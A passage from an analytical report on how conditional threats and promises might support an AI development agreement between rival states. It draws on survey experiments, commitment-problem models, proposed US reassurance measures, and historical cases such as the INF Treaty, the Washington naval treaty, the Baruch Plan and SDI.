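| China kept its earlier agreement | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as the theory predicted. A record of keeping agreements made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. The researchers estimate that this record made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

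But military superiority also helped China get its way, because it strengthened the threat by about twice as much as it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues point out that the median participant thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for the threat to become more believable. A challenger whose threat people already believe may gain much less from more military power.

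The follower's calculation gives the same result. A 10-point rise in B's belief in the threat makes up for a fall of up to 12 points in its belief in the promise. But if B already thinks A is 95 per cent likely to deploy, A can raise that estimate by at most 5 points, so a display of strength that lowers B's belief in the promise by more than 6 points makes agreement harder.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. The participants were members of the public imagining one crisis over islands, and neither change to the story explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in any of the answers. Officials might weigh threats and promises differently, but the researchers found similar results among participants who more closely resembled policymakers.

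### When power is shifting

A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later (see the previous section). In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights, to this problem. The rising side can try to persuade the other not to attack by making concessions now, but it may be unable to concede enough in advance.

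Suppose A and B have 10 points to divide in each of two years. If A races now, it gets 14 of the 20 points, B gets 4 and the race destroys 2. If A waits, B will catch up and leave A only 3 points in the second year. B would therefore have to give A more than 11 points in the first year to make waiting worthwhile, but only 10 are available. Both would prefer a split of 7.5 points a year for A and 2.5 for B to a race, since A would get 15 in total and B would get 5. The deal fails because A knows that B won't settle for 2.5 points in the second year when it could take 7.

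If the agreement capped models at the level of A's current one, A would have to stop training while B caught up. A might sign and then be tempted to leave just before B drew level. To keep A in the agreement, B would have to convince it that an equal B would still respect terms agreed when B was behind.

Negotiators could instead freeze both countries at their current levels, but B would then worry about what A might do with its lead. If A used its existing model to speed up research that the agreement didn't cover, the gap could widen even while both sides complied. B would be giving up its chance to catch up in return for promises from a country that was becoming harder to punish.

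Slowing the shift in power would help. If B caught up only partway and still had to leave A 5 points in the second year, B could persuade A to wait by giving it slightly more than 9 points in the first. An agreement might therefore raise the follower's largest permitted training run in annual steps and compensate the leader at each step.

More openness might not solve the problem. In Powell's reading, Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more confident that it faced a government whose demands it was unwilling to meet. Inspectors might similarly convince B that A does intend to exploit its lead.

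### Commitments a leading AI power could make

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would honor a pledge not to threaten their survival with powerful AI. Unlike A's promise, this pledge would let the United States keep and deploy such AI.

In the model, this promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. A penalty slightly above 1 point is enough in the earlier example because A gains only 1 point by cheating. If cheating let A dominate every rival, the gain might be 50 points. A fine that looks enormous today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

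They also find that a government can't demonstrate restraint in this setting by spending money in advance. An aggressive government would gain more from its rivals' patience than a restrained one would, so it would be willing to pay at least as much to look peaceful.

Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose power. In the model, a rival decides whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage. If the rival would lose 2 points by attacking and 20 by being dominated, it will hold off only while it puts the chance that American leaders will turn aggressive at 10 per cent or less. Bismarck's successors, for example, undermined the reputation for restraint he had built after defeating Austria and France. According to Cebul and colleagues, that reputation had delayed an alliance between France and Russia for several decades.

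Patell and Guest suggest several measures that governments could begin without major technical breakthroughs:

- Regular diplomacy would give rivals some evidence of American intentions and let American officials find out whether their assurances were working. But a private assurance costs nothing to give, so rivals would learn little from it alone.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. However, users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model. Rivals would also need to know that there was no second, unrestricted model.
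- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and tell it sooner about covert operations. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.
- The Pentagon could give Congress more information about its most secret weapons programmes, and appoint people with a record of restraint to oversee them. New rules for AI weapons might alarm rivals, though, by suggesting that the United States expected to build some.

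None of these measures would impose a penalty as large as the possible gain from domination, so Patell and Guest also consider more speculative ones. The United States could put a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike a cash deposit with a repayment date, this arrangement could last indefinitely, so the United States couldn't wait to get its property back before cheating. But the two sides would have to agree on how many chips were enough, and a country able to dominate its rivals might take the chips back by force. To do that, it would have to attack both its rival and the host at about the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

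Engineers could also try to build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to trust the sensors and know that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons. Another system could cut the power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike, but an enemy might fake the signal to shut the centres down. The United States might also build new AI systems without the restriction.

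Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such intrusive arrangements today, but they are more hopeful about partial reassurance. Rivals may need less convincing if they doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, or think that they would eventually catch up. The follower's calculation supports this view, because a target that thinks deployment is 90 per cent likely if it refuses needs to be only slightly more than half sure of the promise.

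### Repeated dealing, third parties and gradual steps

Governments often keep agreements because they expect to need the other side again. Suppose A gains 1 point this year by breaking its agreement with B, but gets 3 fewer points next year if the agreement still matters to it then. A will keep its word if it thinks the chance of that is more than one in three. A longer relationship gives it even more reason to. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can use its reputation as a kind of collateral, since it would lose future bargains by breaking its word.

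They think American assurances helped persuade Libya's leader, Muammar Gadhafi, to give up his nuclear programme in 2003. He had repeatedly asked for a promise that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States arguably broke its assurances by intervening against him in 2011. By then, he had no nuclear programme left to bargain with.

Relying on repeated dealing has the same weakness in AI. If A expects its new model to make B's cooperation unnecessary, A loses little if B stops trusting it. Patell and Guest make a similar point about international reputation, which matters less to a country that others can no longer punish.

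A third party could control the penalty, so that B wouldn't have to be strong enough to impose it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Those sanctions would fall on Iran, so an AI version meant to support A's promise would need a penalty that fell on A, such as the loss of its chips abroad.

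A and B could also begin with small exchanges. B might admit inspectors to one data centre while A delayed its model for a month, and they could extend the arrangement if both complied. Suppose B at first thinks A is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a dishonest A would have a 50 per cent chance of cheating at each step. After three steps without cheating, B should be about 89 per cent confident that A is honest. That is just enough for B to sign even if it thinks A is only 60 per cent likely to carry out its threat.

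A dishonest A could keep every small promise and then break the large one, so B learns more from a step that a dishonest A would be reluctant to take. If A moved a third of its chips to a neutral country before asking B for a permanent cap, that would be more convincing than several one-month delays, especially if A had not planned to deploy in those months anyway.

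## The NATO dual-track decision and the INF Treaty

NATO's decision in December 1979 to station new missiles while offering talks is the closest historical case to country A's threat. It gave the Soviet Union almost four years' warning before deployment began in 1983. In 1987 the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned this class of missile and let each side watch the other destroy its stock. By then NATO had already begun to carry out its threat and the Soviet Union had changed leaders, so historians disagree about how much the threat contributed to the treaty.

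### The Soviet missile and NATO's answer

The SS-20 entered service in the second half of the 1970s. It could carry three nuclear warheads about 5,000 kilometres, far enough to hit targets throughout Western Europe but not the mainland United States. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives its estimated accuracy as 300 metres. Soviet leaders seem to have approved it without considering how the West would respond. Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the arms industry, later said that a handful of defence chiefs made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton report his account in a chapter of *The INF Treaty of 1987*, edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021).

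NATO had fewer troops in Europe than the Soviet bloc and relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to make up the difference, but it had no land-based missiles there that could reach the Soviet Union. If the Soviets fired SS-20s at Western Europe, an American president would have had to either respond with intercontinental missiles, inviting an attack on American cities, or abandon the allies. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, drew attention to this gap in a speech in London in October 1977.

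NATO's answer was 572 missiles with one warhead each, made up of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. According to the communiqué, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images in *NATO's Dual-Track Decision (December 12, 1979)*, the ministers also agreed to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe. The new missiles would start to arrive in late 1983.

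The allies wanted different things from the decision. Schmidt hoped talks would remove the SS-20s. British officials wanted the new missiles in any case. For them, Oliver Barton writes in another chapter of Gassert and colleagues, arms control was "the price, not the prize". A Soviet diplomat who knew this had some reason to doubt that concessions would stop the deployment.

### Four years of refusal

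President Ronald Reagan made the offer specific in a speech on 18 November 1981. The United States would cancel its entire planned missile deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5. Under this "zero option", the Soviets would give up hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for the United States not deploying new ones.

*The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) reports that some American officials suspected Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the later, worldwide version of the proposal, of wanting terms that Moscow would reject. But two of Perle's former colleagues told Cooper that the ban was worldwide because Japan had objected that a limit covering only Europe would let the Soviets move their missiles to Asia.

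The Soviet Union refused the zero option. It wanted the talks to count British and French nuclear weapons, it rejected intrusive inspections, and it appealed directly to people in the West who opposed the missiles. Protesters across Western Europe feared that the Pershing II would make nuclear war more likely by leaving Soviet leaders almost no time to think. The protesters and the Soviet government put its flight time at 5 to 8 minutes, while NATO's experts put it at 15 to 20.

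The protests put pressure on governments that had agreed to take the missiles. In October 1982 the British defence secretary, John Nott, asked Margaret Thatcher to consider a separate British proposal on arms control, so that her government would no longer look like "the creature of the Americans". The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, replied that any hint of second thoughts could endanger the whole programme. Yet British officials had spent that summer studying fallback positions in case the zero option failed. As Reiter would expect, they looked privately for room to manoeuvre while committing themselves in public.

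Elaine Bunn, who worked on the negotiations for the American government, told Cooper that the Soviets "thought that as an Alliance we wouldn't be able to pull it off." If she is right, the Soviet position resembled that of country B when it believes the chance of deployment is below the threshold. Refusing a deal seemed to carry little risk, because the protesters might stop the missiles without any Soviet concessions.

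The first missiles still arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on both intermediate-range and long-range weapons. NATO had failed to get an agreement by threatening deployment alone.

The deployment took years. doc.surf's *NATO Double-Track Decision* lists the cruise missiles planned for each country, and Richter tabulates those in place in November 1987, using data the two sides exchanged for the treaty.

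| Host country | Cruise missiles planned | In place, November 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 119 |
| Italy | 112 | 108 |
| West Germany | 96 | 62 |
| Belgium | 48 | 20 |
| Netherlands | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 464 | 309 |

The United States had deployed all the Pershing IIs, which were based only in West Germany, by the end of 1985. A third of the cruise missiles had not arrived when the treaty was almost ready to sign, so the Soviet Union was negotiating over both missiles that already threatened it and missiles yet to arrive.

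### From the walkout to the treaty

In January 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed with his American counterpart, George Shultz, to start new talks on intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and weapons in space. Mikhail Gorbachev took power two months later.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages, the first of which would have removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, not Gorbachev's reformist advisers. The General Staff's chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had prepared it in secret. He wanted to get rid of the Pershing IIs and keep the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, and he did not expect the Americans to accept.

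At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French weapons and came close to accepting the zero option. But he would sign only if the United States also limited its research into missile defence, which Reagan refused. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev later argued in a memorandum that to get a larger treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president, Gorbachev first needed a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The Politburo agreed to drop the missile defence condition the day after the memorandum, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February 1987.

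The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March. By July, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), the Soviets had agreed in principle that the two sides would exchange data, inspect each other's bases and watch the missiles' destruction.

The United States made a second, smaller deployment threat during the treaty negotiations. The treaty was to cover missiles that could fly 500 kilometres or more, and the Soviet Oka missile, which NATO called the SS-23, had flown only 400 in tests. In Moscow in April 1987, Shultz told Gorbachev that if the Soviets kept the Oka, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev gave it up. The warning was not the only reason, since his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had agreed in principle the day before. Still, Gorbachev, who already wanted a treaty, conceded within a single visit, whereas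 his predecessors had conceded nothing in four years under the much larger threat of 1979.

Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the room while they made this concession. The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, called it a "state crime". Gorbachev was able to replace him in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow.

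One obstacle was West Germany's shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, whose warheads the Americans controlled. The United States would not include an ally's missiles in a bilateral treaty, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to destroy them separately. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

### What the two sides destroyed, and how they checked

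The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 of them.

| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The Soviet Union therefore gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Neither side had to destroy its nuclear warheads, and Gassert and colleagues cite a 1990 report that the United States was about to turn its Pershing II warheads into bombs.

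Verification began with each government giving the other a list of how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them, which covered 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones. From July 1988, inspectors had two months to visit these sites and check the lists. Soldiers then took the missiles to a few destruction sites and burned, crushed, cut up or exploded them while inspectors from the other side watched. During the first six months, each side could also get rid of up to 100 missiles by launching them without warheads.

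The negotiators also guarded against one side gaining an advantage while the missiles were being destroyed. The Soviets had more missiles, so if both sides had destroyed the same number each month, the Soviets would have stayed ahead until the end. Instead, the treaty required each side to cut its deployed intermediate-range missiles to a level carrying no more than 180 warheads within 29 months, and to zero within three years.

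Short-notice inspections covered the possibility that somebody had hidden missiles or brought them back. Richter sets out the procedure:

- The inspecting country gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not yet say where it wanted to go.
- Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team named a site from the agreed list. The host had one hour to stop anyone removing missiles or launchers from it, and nine hours to get the team there.
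- Up to ten inspectors could then search the site for 24 hours, including any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Each side also stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other side's missile plants.

The Soviet Union had resisted inspections of this kind for decades. But in March 1987 it proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the United States would accept on its own territory.

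### What changed the Soviet position

George Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner describes this view as conventional wisdom and disputes it. Cooper, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to bargain this way with Russia and China today, interviewed American officials who had worked on the treaty. They were sure that the deployment was essential. Their best evidence is that the Soviets returned to the talks in January 1985, before Gorbachev was in charge.

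Others give Gorbachev most of the credit. In 1991, the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen stressed Gorbachev's "new thinking" about security and argued that "peace through strength" did not explain the treaty. Amy Woolf, a former analyst for Congress, and Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control expert, also see the treaty mainly as part of Gorbachev's effort to reform the Soviet economy and improve relations with the West. Cooper replies that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power.

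The Soviet return to the talks in 1985 suggests that the boycott had failed and that Soviet leaders knew it. But they came back without accepting the American terms. Gorbachev did not drop the demand to count British and French weapons until 1986.

Soviet records support both sides on different points. While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev compared the Pershing II to "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists said that the missile lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack, but Gorbachev and his generals never believed them. Their fear of such an attack made them willing to make concessions to have the missile removed. It is hard to see why any Soviet government would have scrapped 654 SS-20s if NATO had deployed nothing and had no plans to.

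But fear of the Pershing IIs doesn't explain the rest of what Gorbachev gave up. If military pressure had driven the whole process, the generals would probably have pushed for the concessions. They wanted the Pershing IIs gone, but they fought the decision on the Oka for months, and some never accepted it. Gorbachev also separated the treaty from missile defence at a time when his fear of the United States was fading. Soviet scientists had told him that the American defence system wouldn't work, and two summits had given him some trust in Reagan.

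Even before NATO's decision, Soviet military planners had their own reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons in Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that an army crossing a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, though official plans called for 150, and that most of its soldiers would die of radiation. A nuclear war would therefore have wasted the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Savranskaya and Blanton think the crisis in relations after 1979 confined this thinking to the planners until Gorbachev arrived. If they are right, NATO's threat may have delayed the change in Soviet policy as well as rewarding it.

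The peace movements probably made the threat less believable before 1983, which would have encouraged the Soviets to wait, but public pressure for disarmament also made it hard for NATO to withdraw its offer. By 1987 Thatcher and Kohl both disliked the zero option, because it would remove missiles they had defended at home for years and leave Western Europe facing larger Soviet forces. In February the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his West German counterpart that he had reservations, but that NATO couldn't reject the idea while the 1979 decision stood. Thatcher, who faced an election in June, publicly supported the zero option in May. The allies had advertised the offer for so long that they had to honour it when the Soviets accepted it.

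Reagan, unlike some of his allies, wanted the offer to succeed. He had long hoped to abolish nuclear weapons, and he needed a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. His desire for a deal made his promise to cancel the missiles easier to believe, as with the determined A in the previous section.

The evidence on Soviet motives is still uneven. Cooper's witnesses were Americans defending a policy they had worked on. Savranskaya and Blanton use Politburo notes and interviews with Soviet officers, but the archives of the General Staff remain closed. The available evidence suggests that the deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason to make concessions in exchange for the missiles' removal, and that Gorbachev was willing to make concessions earlier leaders had refused. Nobody can say whether the Soviet Union would eventually have made them if he had not come to power.

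### Why these missiles could be traded

The threat was easy to understand because NATO had specified the number of missiles and a date, and Soviet intelligence could follow the progress of the bases. Putting the missiles in other countries made the threat harder to carry out, since governments had to get the decision through reluctant parliaments, and the Netherlands had still received none in 1987. But those difficulties also made the missiles' arrival stronger evidence of NATO's resolve, because a government that had accepted such political damage at home was unlikely to be bluffing about the remaining deployments.

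The bargain also remained possible after NATO deployed the missiles, because the United States could still withdraw and destroy them, which a developer cannot do with published model weights. While they were deployed, the Pershing IIs kept the Soviets under the same pressure, so NATO didn't need a new threat after the first one failed.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty made up only 3 or 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals, so neither superpower had to give up much of its nuclear strength. The United States kept its sea- and air-launched missiles, and both sides kept their intercontinental weapons. If one side had cheated, the other could still have retaliated, so it could wait for evidence before responding. Missiles and launchers are also large and kept at bases, and an inspector who sees one sawn in half can be confident that it won't be used.

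### How the treaty ended

The inspections ended in 2001, as agreed, but the ban continued without a time limit. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of developing a new missile that violated the ban. Russia denied this, and the two governments argued for more than four years.

By then neither side could send inspectors to look at the missile. Even in the 1990s, inspectors had reported only what they saw. The treaty provided no judge, so each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. America's allies had to rely on intelligence. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, at first said only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment", though the allies later formally backed the American accusation.

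President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. On 1 February 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the treaty would end in six months unless Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance". The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that both countries suspended their participation the next day and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

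Pompeo's statement was a conditional threat meant to save an agreement, and it failed. One possible reason is that it came with little assurance that the United States would stay in the treaty if Russia destroyed the disputed missile. Russian officials could reasonably have doubted that it would, since both governments felt constrained by the treaty, which did not bind China, and China was building missiles of the banned type. The United States may also have been threatening something Russia was prepared to accept, since the end of the treaty freed Russia to build such missiles openly.

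Better inspections would have helped, but they might not have settled every dispute. The Oka had already shown how hard it was to check a missile's range. In October 1987, two months before the signing, Soviet officials privately recorded that a modified version could fly up to 600 kilometres, and recommended that the Americans still be told only the tested figure of 400. Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy the missile, so the discrepancy did no harm. If he had insisted on keeping it, American inspectors could have counted and measured every Oka without learning how far it would fly.

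## Other weapons programmes used as bargaining chips

NATO's missiles became a bargaining chip, a programme that a government offers to cancel or limit in exchange for a concession. Supporters of the tactic often cite the INF Treaty, but one success can't show how often the tactic fails. Two of six other cases between 1921 and 1986 produced treaties.

### American battleships and the Washington treaty

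In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, enough to challenge Britain as the leading naval power. Most were still unfinished when the United States opened a naval conference in Washington in November 1921. In his opening speech, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the other delegations by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them under construction, if Britain scrapped 19 and Japan 17. He proposed that all three then stop building such ships for ten years.

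The unspoken threat was that the United States would otherwise finish its fleet. Britain was heavily in debt after the First World War and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, so neither could easily keep up. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, and Senator William Borah had led a popular campaign for naval cuts. Hughes was therefore offering to scrap some ships that the United States might never have completed.

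Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, although Japan had wanted three and a half. Japan accepted after Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also been reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew how far Japan would give way.

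The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so a country could hardly have hidden one. A ship's exact weight was harder to judge, and some later cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed. The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, but the treaty limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, and navies began competing to build them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

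### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

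This was more an offer than a threat, since Baruch set no deadline and announced no new weapon. However, the United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested two at Bikini Atoll that July.

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project and let foreigners manage its nuclear industry while the United States still had its bombs. Even if the Americans later dismantled every one, they would still know how to make more. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

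The American experts whose report Baruch adapted doubted that inspectors alone could catch a government diverting nuclear material, so they wanted an international body to run the plants itself. That would have made cheating harder, but it would also have required much bigger concessions from a secretive dictatorship. A less demanding plan might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his spies had obtained American designs, and relations between the wartime allies were already deteriorating.

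In 1967, the Soviet Union again refused to stop while it was behind, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing both sides' nuclear forces and giving up missile defence. As Cooper points out, the Soviets were catching up in nuclear weapons and appeared to be ahead in missile defence, so both parts of the proposal would have put them at a disadvantage. By the early 1980s, the Soviets had the larger nuclear force and supported a freeze, which the Reagan administration opposed because it would lock in the Soviet lead.

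### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

After the Soviet refusal in 1967, the United States went ahead with its own defence against ballistic missiles. The government kept changing the system's purpose, as Woolf (2020) recounts in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*. Officials first wanted it to protect the whole country from a Soviet attack, then cities from a small Chinese one. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and assigned it to defend missile and bomber bases.

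That August, an amendment to deny Safeguard its funding failed in the Senate by one vote, which Vice President Spiro Agnew cast. When opponents tried again in 1970, the administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun the previous November. Some members of Congress replied that research money would give the negotiators enough to bargain with. Others thought the Soviets would give up nothing in return for a system the United States had not committed to deploying, and their argument prevailed.

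The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, with 100 launchers per site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The United States soon closed its site in North Dakota because it wasn't worth the cost, while the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

Satellites made the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fairly easy to check, since missile defence required enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American intelligence spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

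Cooper thinks American programmes helped change the Soviet position. In 1967 the Soviets would not even discuss limits on missile defence, yet they signed a treaty less than five years later, long before Gorbachev could have influenced the decision. Woolf replies that the Soviets probably knew how little support Safeguard had and may have discounted it. They may also have doubted that missile defence was affordable or would work.

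Under either explanation, another American weapon could have mattered more than Safeguard. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads, which could overwhelm a defence by giving it too many targets. This gave the Soviets less reason to keep paying for a large defensive system. Cooper credits both these missiles and Safeguard, but the treaty limited only Safeguard, so part of the pressure may have come from a weapon the United States never gave up.

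### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each one to a different target. The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in 1968. In April 1970, two months before the first deployment, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

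American negotiators offered that month to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but they insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which its government had long refused. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them finish developing a technology the Americans had already tested. Without inspectors, nobody could have checked what Soviet factories were making. Neither government wanted a ban enough to change its terms.

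For a short time, a ban on flight tests might have been enough to stop both sides from deploying MIRVs. Each side could watch the other's tests with radar and other sensors, and neither would have relied on an untested system. Once testing was complete, such a ban could no longer help, and satellite photographs of closed silos couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. Negotiators of the 1979 SALT II agreement therefore counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it had them.

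The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but not the number of warheads. The Soviets matched American MIRV technology, which put several warheads on one missile, within about five years and used it on larger missiles. American planners came to fear that the biggest, the SS-18, could destroy American missiles in a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the SALT talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs.

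In 1993, when Russia could barely afford to maintain its existing force, it agreed in the START II treaty to give up multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In Woolf's account, NATO's enlargement, its war over Kosovo and American work on missile defence repeatedly reminded Russia of its weakness. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia later developed a new missile to carry ten warheads. American strength had helped obtain favourable terms, but it gave Russia little reason to keep to them once it could rebuild.

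### Carter's two tracks on anti-satellite weapons

In 1976 the Soviet Union resumed testing an anti-satellite weapon that flew close to a satellite and exploded. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter decided that American diplomats would try to negotiate limits on such weapons while the Pentagon developed its own, a small homing missile that an F-15 fighter could launch. This policy was similar to the one NATO adopted two years later.

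The two sides held three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979, and the Soviets conducted no anti-satellite tests between May 1978 and April 1980. But they could not agree on what to limit. The Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle interfere with a satellite. Observers could detect a test in orbit but could not find every stored interceptor, and Pentagon officials worried that the Soviets might hide a few. A few would be enough to do serious harm because the United States depended on a small number of military satellites.

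The third round ended in June 1979, and the governments did not hold another after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. The invasion only partly explains why the talks ended, since the two sides already disagreed about scope and verification. The American threat was also distant. The F-15 weapon did not destroy a satellite until September 1985, whereas the Soviets already had a crude but working weapon during the talks.

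Congress then barred further American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviets did not test, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988. For a time, neither side tested its weapon, even though they had never signed a treaty.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative at Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which included plans for weapons in space. Robert McFarlane, an adviser who helped launch it, hoped to trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles, but Reagan wanted to build it.

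The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 broke down over SDI. The talks went beyond intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces, and the two leaders even discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted the United States to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep its SDI work inside laboratories, but Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit.

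Reagan tried to reassure Gorbachev by promising to share the finished missile defence. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. He had good reason to doubt the promise, because a future president would have had to keep it when the Soviet Union might no longer have been able to retaliate.

Verification would have been difficult too. Satellites and radars could have detected many tests in space, but not indoor research. The two governments also disagreed about how much testing the ABM Treaty already allowed.

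Cooper counts SDI as part of the leverage that produced the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the superpowers signed in 1991. Soviet leaders feared SDI at first, and that fear may have helped bring Gorbachev to Reykjavik in 1986 with such large offers. But they later dropped their demand for limits on SDI and agreed to conclude START without them. By then Gorbachev no longer expected the defence to work. If SDI was a bargaining chip, the United States got START without trading it. Reagan's refusal to trade it at Reykjavik also meant losing the larger agreement on offer there.

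| Case | What refusal would bring | Could the owner trade it? | Could others check a limit? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American battleships, 1921–22 | A larger American fleet | Yes; Congress was reluctant to pay | Mostly, by watching shipyards | Treaty, expired 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A continuing American monopoly | The bombs, but not the knowledge | Only with control of mines and plants | No agreement |
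| Safeguard, 1969–72 | American missile defences | Yes; Senate support was narrow | Yes, largely by satellite | Treaty, ended 2002 |
| Multiple warheads, 1970 | A more powerful American arsenal | Yes, but neither side wanted a ban enough | Tests, but not warheads in silos | Both sides deployed them |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1977–79 | An American weapon years later | Yes, but the Pentagon was wary | Tests, but not hidden interceptors | No treaty; later pause in testing |
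| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1986 | A possible future defence | No; Reagan wanted it | Many space tests, but not laboratory work | No deal at Reykjavik |

### Why chips stop being chips

Battleships and missile defence radars were large, slow to build and easy to see. Both American programmes were also in trouble at home, so presidents could give them up with little resistance. But that kind of trouble also makes a threat to build less believable. Woolf notes that people describe Safeguard in contradictory ways, since the system could hardly show America's commitment to missile defence if America was ready to give it up.

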